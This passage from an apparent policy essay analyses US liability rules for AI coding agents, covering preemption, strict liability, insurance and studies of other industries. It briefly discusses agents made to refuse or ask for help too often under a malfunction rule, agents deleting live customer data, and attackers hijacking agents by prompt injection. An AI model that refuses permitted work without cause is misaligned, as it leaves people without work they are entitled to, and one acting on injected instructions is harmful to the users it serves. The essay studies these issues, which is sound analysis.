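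Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* finds that a March draft by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn would leave many state laws in place, although it aims to create a single federal rulebook. A later draft combines a federal duty of care with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

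Whether an override would end design-defect suits depends on its exact words. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman fell from a motorboat and the propeller killed her. Her husband sued because the motor had no propeller guard. A federal statute barred states from having their own "law or regulation" on boat safety equipment, but the Supreme Court held that those words did not cover claims under judge-made tort law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a federal statute barred state "requirements" for medical devices that differed from federal ones, and the Court held that this word did cover tort claims over a federally approved catheter.

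An override of state "laws on AI development" would more closely resemble the boating statute, particularly if Congress added a clause preserving common-law claims, as it did for boats. *Barker* would then probably survive, since it is a judge-made rule about products in general. California's section 1714.46 would be more likely to be overridden, because it is a statute that expressly addresses AI.

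The White House's policy framework would set one national standard while letting states keep enforcing laws that protect children, consumers and public safety. According to The Fulcrum, it also opposes open-ended liability and says developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Applying that principle to prompt injection could produce the opposite result from the European Union directive, because an attacker who hijacks an agent is a third party misusing it, even if the agent lacked a safeguard that would have stopped the attack.

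### Objections

On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Hawley argued that agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should pay for the damage. Most of his fellow Republicans were more concerned about China. Rick Scott said the country had to remain competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst said it must keep innovating and not fall behind. A year earlier, Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy.

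The argument about competition is weaker against liability than against licensing or a pause, because a Chinese company that sells an agent in the United States would be liable under the same rules. The AI LEAD Act would bar foreign developers from deploying in the United States until they had named a representative to receive lawsuits. The argument is stronger for models that anyone can download. If a claimant cannot sue a foreign developer in an American court, the bill would let the claimant recover from the business that deployed the model, so an American company could pay for a defect in a Chinese model.

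Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised the separate problem that hacking laws often require proof of intent. That standard was written for human offenders, and nobody may have intended what an agent did. The Hawley-Murphy bill avoids part of this problem by basing liability on what the developer knew or should have known about its agent's abilities, not on whether it intended a particular attack. Imposing prison sentences on that basis would still be a large step, though this objection is much weaker for civil damages.

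Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, even though he also praised the common law as flexible enough to handle new situations. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, likewise argues that existing law is not enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits under existing law, not new rules, but that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents at all. Hugging Face's weak position in both product liability and negligence supports their doubts.

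## What each rule would lead developers to do

Ohm and Weil want stricter liability for AI developers, partly because they expect it to make agents safer. Its effect on safety depends on how companies respond. They can change how carefully they build an agent (what economists call the level of care), and how much people use it and for which jobs (the level of activity).

### Care and activity

In the earlier hypothetical example, a narrow gate cut expected harm from $0.40 a session to $0.12, at a cost of a quarter of a cent. Under the risk-utility test, a maker that installs the gate owes nothing for the remaining errors, so the victims bear the $0.12. Under full strict liability, the maker pays for all the harm its agent causes, including the $0.12, whether or not the agent is defective.

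Both rules should lead makers to install the same gate. If every victim sued and won, a maker without the gate would owe $0.40 a session under either rule. Installing it would save the maker $0.40 a session under risk-utility and $0.28 under strict liability. Both amounts far exceed the gate's cost.

The difference is in how much people then use the agent. In an invented example, a session costs the maker $2.00 to run, and competition would push the price to about $2.00 under risk-utility and $2.12 under strict liability. A customer who values a session at $2.05 would buy it only under risk-utility. If the errors hurt strangers, her session costs society $0.07 more than it is worth, and only strict liability prevents that loss.

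If the errors hurt the customer herself and she knows the risk, she will decline the session under either rule. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, illustrate this with a widget that costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm on average. A well-informed buyer treats the price as $11 whether or not the maker is liable. Without liability, a buyer who thinks the harm is only $0.75 will buy a widget she values at $10.85 and lose $0.15. Liability prevents this by raising the price to $11. Customers of coding agents can easily overestimate or underestimate the risk because they have no reliable figure for how often an agent deletes live data.

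If expected harm averages 12 cents per session, adding that to the price would hardly affect the use of an agent that saves $20 of work. But if all the harm comes from the 1% of sessions in which the agent can reach live data, each of those sessions carries $12 of expected harm. A strictly liable maker would then have good reason to charge more for access to live systems, or to refuse it for small jobs. Under a risk-utility test, the maker would have that reason only if a plaintiff could present the restriction as a safer design.

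Strict liability also encourages safeguards that no plaintiff would think to propose. If the maker finds a check that halves the remaining harm for $0.01 a session, it saves $0.05 by adding it, even if no outside expert would have discovered it. Polinsky and Shavell point out that courts, like customers and regulators, may miss a worthwhile precaution because they don't know how well it works.

But a customer who expects full compensation has less reason to keep backups. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi, 2012) explains that economists therefore usually combine strict liability with a rule that accounts for the victim's own carelessness.

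### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil bases his case on activity levels. As Ramakrishnan summarizes it, courts in negligence cases consider which precautions a developer should have added, so a developer that added all of them is not liable for deciding to release a dangerous model. Some failures also come from behavior that nobody can yet predict or prevent, so a court cannot identify a missing precaution. The risk-utility test has the same gap, because a plaintiff cannot propose an alternative design that nobody knows how to build.

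Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law overlooks some choices about whether or how much to do something. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route endangers more pedestrians, yet few judges would let a jury call the detour negligent. But he thinks courts would treat the release of a dangerous model differently. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent; developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

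His answer works well for a model that encourages suicide or steals, but less well for a useful coding agent that rarely makes errors. With the gate installed, the hypothetical agent makes a destructive error about once in 333,000 sessions, and a jury is unlikely to compare it to a drug that nobody should take. Victims would bear the remaining losses, as Weil says.

*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes strict liability for only a subset of AI harms. Existing law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, but that rule would seldom help someone harmed by an agent. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply it to sellers of dangerous things, and that the *Restatement (Third)* excludes activities in common usage. Coding agents are already in common usage, so a legislature would probably have to create the rule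 that paper proposes.

### How makers would respond to each test

A maker that expects courts to apply the risk-utility test can protect itself by testing its agent, keeping the results, and copying safeguards that rivals have shown to work. Copying takes away the plaintiff's easiest alternative design. The maker may also add approval prompts mainly to shift blame. If a customer clicks "approve" before a deletion, the maker can say the customer caused the loss, even though Anthropic's experiment suggests most people would have clicked. A prompt is also much cheaper than a second model that reviews every action.

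Claude Code's recent history is some evidence against this prediction. Many users had been turning off its approval prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic made its classifier the default reviewer on several plans. Commercial pressure therefore led the company away from prompts, and a plaintiff can now use Anthropic's published results to argue that a prompt alone is a poor design. The prediction may hold better for agents sold to large organizations, whose managers often want a record of who approved what.

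Where courts rely on consumer expectations, a maker can reduce its liability by advertising modestly and warning prominently. Cursor's maker would have been safer without the phrase "Destructive Guardrails". But customers pay for agents that can work unattended, so many makers will be tempted to promise a great deal in the product's name and disclaim it in the instructions, as Tesla did, unless courts disregard such disclaimers. Honest warnings would help somewhat, because a customer who knows that an agent sometimes deletes live data can keep the agent away from it.

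A malfunction rule gives makers a direct reason to improve reliability, since they pay for clear failures without a long dispute over design. Geistfeld's "perfection tax" would also give them a reason not to state safety goals. But developers now use written goals to train models. Ramakrishnan describes how a developer sets out principles of behavior in a "constitution" or "spec", which helps generate training data. A developer worried about liability would find it hard to abandon those goals but much easier to stop publishing them. That might not make the model more dangerous, but it would make the model harder for outsiders to judge.

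A malfunction rule could also lead developers to make agents too cautious. A developer that is liable when its agent deletes the wrong file, but not when the agent declines to delete the right one, gains by making the agent refuse or ask for help too often. Competition limits this, since irritated customers can switch to a rival's agent.

### Fear of creating evidence

These predictions all assume that a maker wants to know how dangerous its agent is, but Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage a company from finding out. Test results may help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, and proof of knowledge can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of cars, chemicals and household goods have the same reason to avoid testing, but federal regulators can require them to test or disclose. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable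 regime for AI. He notes that California and New York require frontier developers to disclose their precautions against catastrophic misuse, a category that excludes losses like PocketOS's.

Strict liability would not remove the problem, because evidence that a company knew of a risk would still support punitive damages. It could even make things worse. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If an attacker uses a downloaded copy, the victims may never prove which model was involved, whereas a model on the developer's servers can leave a log. The developer benefits from being harder to trace under either rule, but only under negligence might a jury count the decision to publish as careless. An agent maker could benefit in a similar way by keeping less detailed logs.

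Some developers publish damaging results, as Anthropic did with its classifier's miss rate and its testers' approval of dangerous commands. But the company reported the testers' results while promoting a product that had done much better than the testers, so it also had a commercial motive. A developer with an embarrassing result and no product to promote would have much less reason to publish.

Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits alone cannot solve this problem, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check how developers investigate risks. His argument is persuasive, because if a rule makes it expensive for companies to know about risks, some will choose not to find out about them.

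### Losses too large to pay

Liability also gives a company little reason to prevent losses greater than its total assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, and without any of them the risk of that harm is 2%. The table shows what each regime would cost the developer under strict liability.

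| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to others | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Because the developer can never lose more than its $5 billion, its expected loss is small. The developer would choose the basic regime, although the comprehensive one would prevent another $1.8 billion of expected harm for an extra $190 million.

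Ramakrishnan's figures only partly support his argument that negligence works better here because a careful developer owes nothing. If courts accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million on it and avoid liability, because the alternative would cost $60 million. If courts demanded the comprehensive regime, the developer would still do better to buy the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Negligence helps only when the required precaution costs less than the developer expects to lose without it.

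A small agent maker could reach this point without any catastrophe. If a faulty update made a start-up's agent delete 500 customers' databases, and each customer lost $40,000, the damages would be $20 million, which the start-up might not have.

### Insurance

Weil and colleagues would make insurance compulsory for some uses of AI, so that victims could collect from an insurer when the company could not pay. Insurance could also influence design, because an insurer that priced the risk accurately would charge less for an agent with a good gate. That would give the maker a financial reason to add one before any lawsuit. Weil and colleagues also want larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure.

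Insurers will find the risk hard to price. Weil and colleagues warn that if only a few companies develop frontier models, one model's failure could affect many products at once. An insurer can spread the cost of unrelated accidents, but a single bad model update might produce claims from thousands of customers in one week. Insurers have already begun to limit their exposure. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Standard general liability policies also exclude most claims for lost electronic data, so an agent maker needs specialist cover with or without the AI exclusions.

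Geistfeld objects that strict liability could leave victims worse off even if it made AI safer. In an abstract reproduced by Robinette, he argues that a company's liability insurance often pays for injuries already covered by the victim's own policy, and that the public pays for both through higher prices. He gives health insurance as an example, and Polinsky and Shavell put the share of Americans who have it at about 85%. The objection is weaker for lost data, because a small business is much less likely to have insurance against a coding agent wiping its records. It would not apply to PocketOS if the company had no such policy.

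### Benefits the maker cannot capture

Strict liability could also discourage useful work. Ramakrishnan's main objection to a general strict liability rule is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does without being paid for all the good. For example, if a user asks for code that has both innocent and malicious uses, the developer earns little from the innocent use but could owe a great deal for the malicious one, so it has a strong incentive to make the model refuse.

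Weil proposes subsidizing AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the model's behavior, since the developer would receive it whether or not the model wrote the code. He argues that the subsidy would have to reward that capability specifically, and he doubts that any legislature could design such a scheme.

The objection is fairly weak for an ordinary coding session, where the customer gets most of the benefit and pays for it. It is much stronger for a free model that outside researchers use to study safety, or for an agent that finds security flaws in software that millions of strangers rely on.

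### Evidence from other industries

Hylton (2013) cautions that economic theory can only predict the incentives product liability creates, and that any reliable judgment of its overall effect needs empirical work. No empirical studies concern agents, and the available studies of older products give mixed results.

Viscusi and Michael Moore studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s and compared their liability costs with their research spending. At the average level of liability, these costs were associated with about 15% higher research intensity. At very high levels the relationship reversed, and companies introduced fewer new products. Viscusi says causality is still hard to sort out. He also found higher liability costs, relative to sales, in industries with rapid technological change. He takes this as a sign that courts dislike novelty, but new technology may simply cause more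 accidents. The study suggests that moderate liability need not stop innovation in agents, though it can't show what level would be moderate for an AI company.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, provide better evidence on what happens once people sue. They followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020 and measured new products by applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). During active mass litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants were about 40% less likely to submit an application for a new product in the affected category. Applications from other companies in that category also fell, but by less. The decline did not spread to other categories, patenting did not fall, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier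 ones.

Galasso and Luo tested whether the lawsuits caused the decline by using two features of regulation that changed the chance of litigation. The first was the *Riegel* decision of 2008, after which suits over the most strictly reviewed devices dropped. The second was an FDA system that collected reports of adverse events for 100 product categories between 1999 and 2019 but never disclosed them. Both tests supported the main result. The second also gives some support to the argument about fear of evidence, because the likelihood of litigation depended on whether the reports were public.

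The safety finding is encouraging for agents, but the two industries move at very different speeds. A coding-agent maker that held back new products for seven years would probably lose all its customers. It would more likely withhold particular features, such as access to live databases, and keep releasing everything else. Galasso and Luo add that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation, because the change may be evidence against the original. A maker that followed this advice strictly would be slow to fix the flaw that led to the lawsuit.

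An earlier study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), examined a relationship closer to that between Anthropic and Cursor's maker. Companies that supplied polymers for medical implants faced a surge in liability risk after the maker of a jaw implant went bankrupt and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. Large suppliers then withdrew from the market, and innovation in implants fell sharply, although the suppliers' own patenting showed no significant change. A model developer could likewise stop selling to small agent makers if it feared paying for their mistakes. That seems less likely than it was for DuPont, because agents are a central market for model developers, while DuPont's expected profits from implants were small compared with the liability.

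Polinsky and Shavell doubt that product liability makes widely sold products much safer, since companies already fear losing customers and have to satisfy regulators. They review studies of three industries:

- **Small aircraft.** Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Fatal accident rates had been falling for years, and after liability increased they fell more slowly.
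- **Motor vehicles.** A statistical study covering 1950 to 1988 found essentially no effect on deaths. In five case studies, the same researcher concluded that liability was never necessary for a safety improvement, though it may have brought some improvements forward.
- **Childhood vaccines.** Suits against makers of one combined vaccine rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 in 1985–1987. The vaccine's safety did not change.

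Polinsky and Shavell add that, for every dollar victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. If the same were true for agents, paying victims the remaining $0.12 a session would cost more than $0.24 in total, and the higher price would drive away some customers whose sessions were worth having.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this evidence, which they describe as anecdotes, a few inconclusive studies and some economic theory, is far too weak to justify abolishing a body of law. They object that Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much. They also argue that people wrongfully injured by a company should be able to hold it accountable, whatever the effect on accident rates. Their criticism of the evidence is fair, because a study that finds no measurable effect may have missed a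 small one, and Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that markets and regulation may be unusually strong in the three industries.

Half of Polinsky and Shavell's argument relies on regulation, and it doesn't apply to agents because no regulator approves a coding agent as the FDA approves a device. The other half, which relies on market pressure, has some force. Replit and Railway each announced new safeguards within weeks of an accident, without a court judgment against them. Publicity and the fear of losing customers seem to have been enough. But both companies were responding to customers who could leave and tell others to do the same.

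### Different rules for different victims

Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company harms strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers cannot punish it by buying something else. The car-rental businesses had no Cursor subscription to cancel, and Hugging Face was not the customer in OpenAI's hacking tests. Weil's argument about activity levels is also strongest here, because a customer has no financial reason to use an agent less when someone else bears the loss. Current law does close to the opposite of what these arguments support, because the economic loss rule leaves such strangers with the weakest claims.

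Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single rule will work for all AI. They would choose among negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation based on the use and the type of harm, considering also whether insurance is available. For agents, a court or legislature might keep the risk-utility test for harm to paying customers, who can compare products and keep backups, and impose strict liability when an agent breaks into a stranger's system.

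Abraham and Sharkey recognize that such variety goes against tort law's long movement towards uniform standards, and they leave open whether courts can manage it. A single accident can also involve both kinds of victim, as the PocketOS deletion did. If a different rule applied to each, the maker might owe the rental businesses for a day without bookings but owe PocketOS nothing for the lost database.
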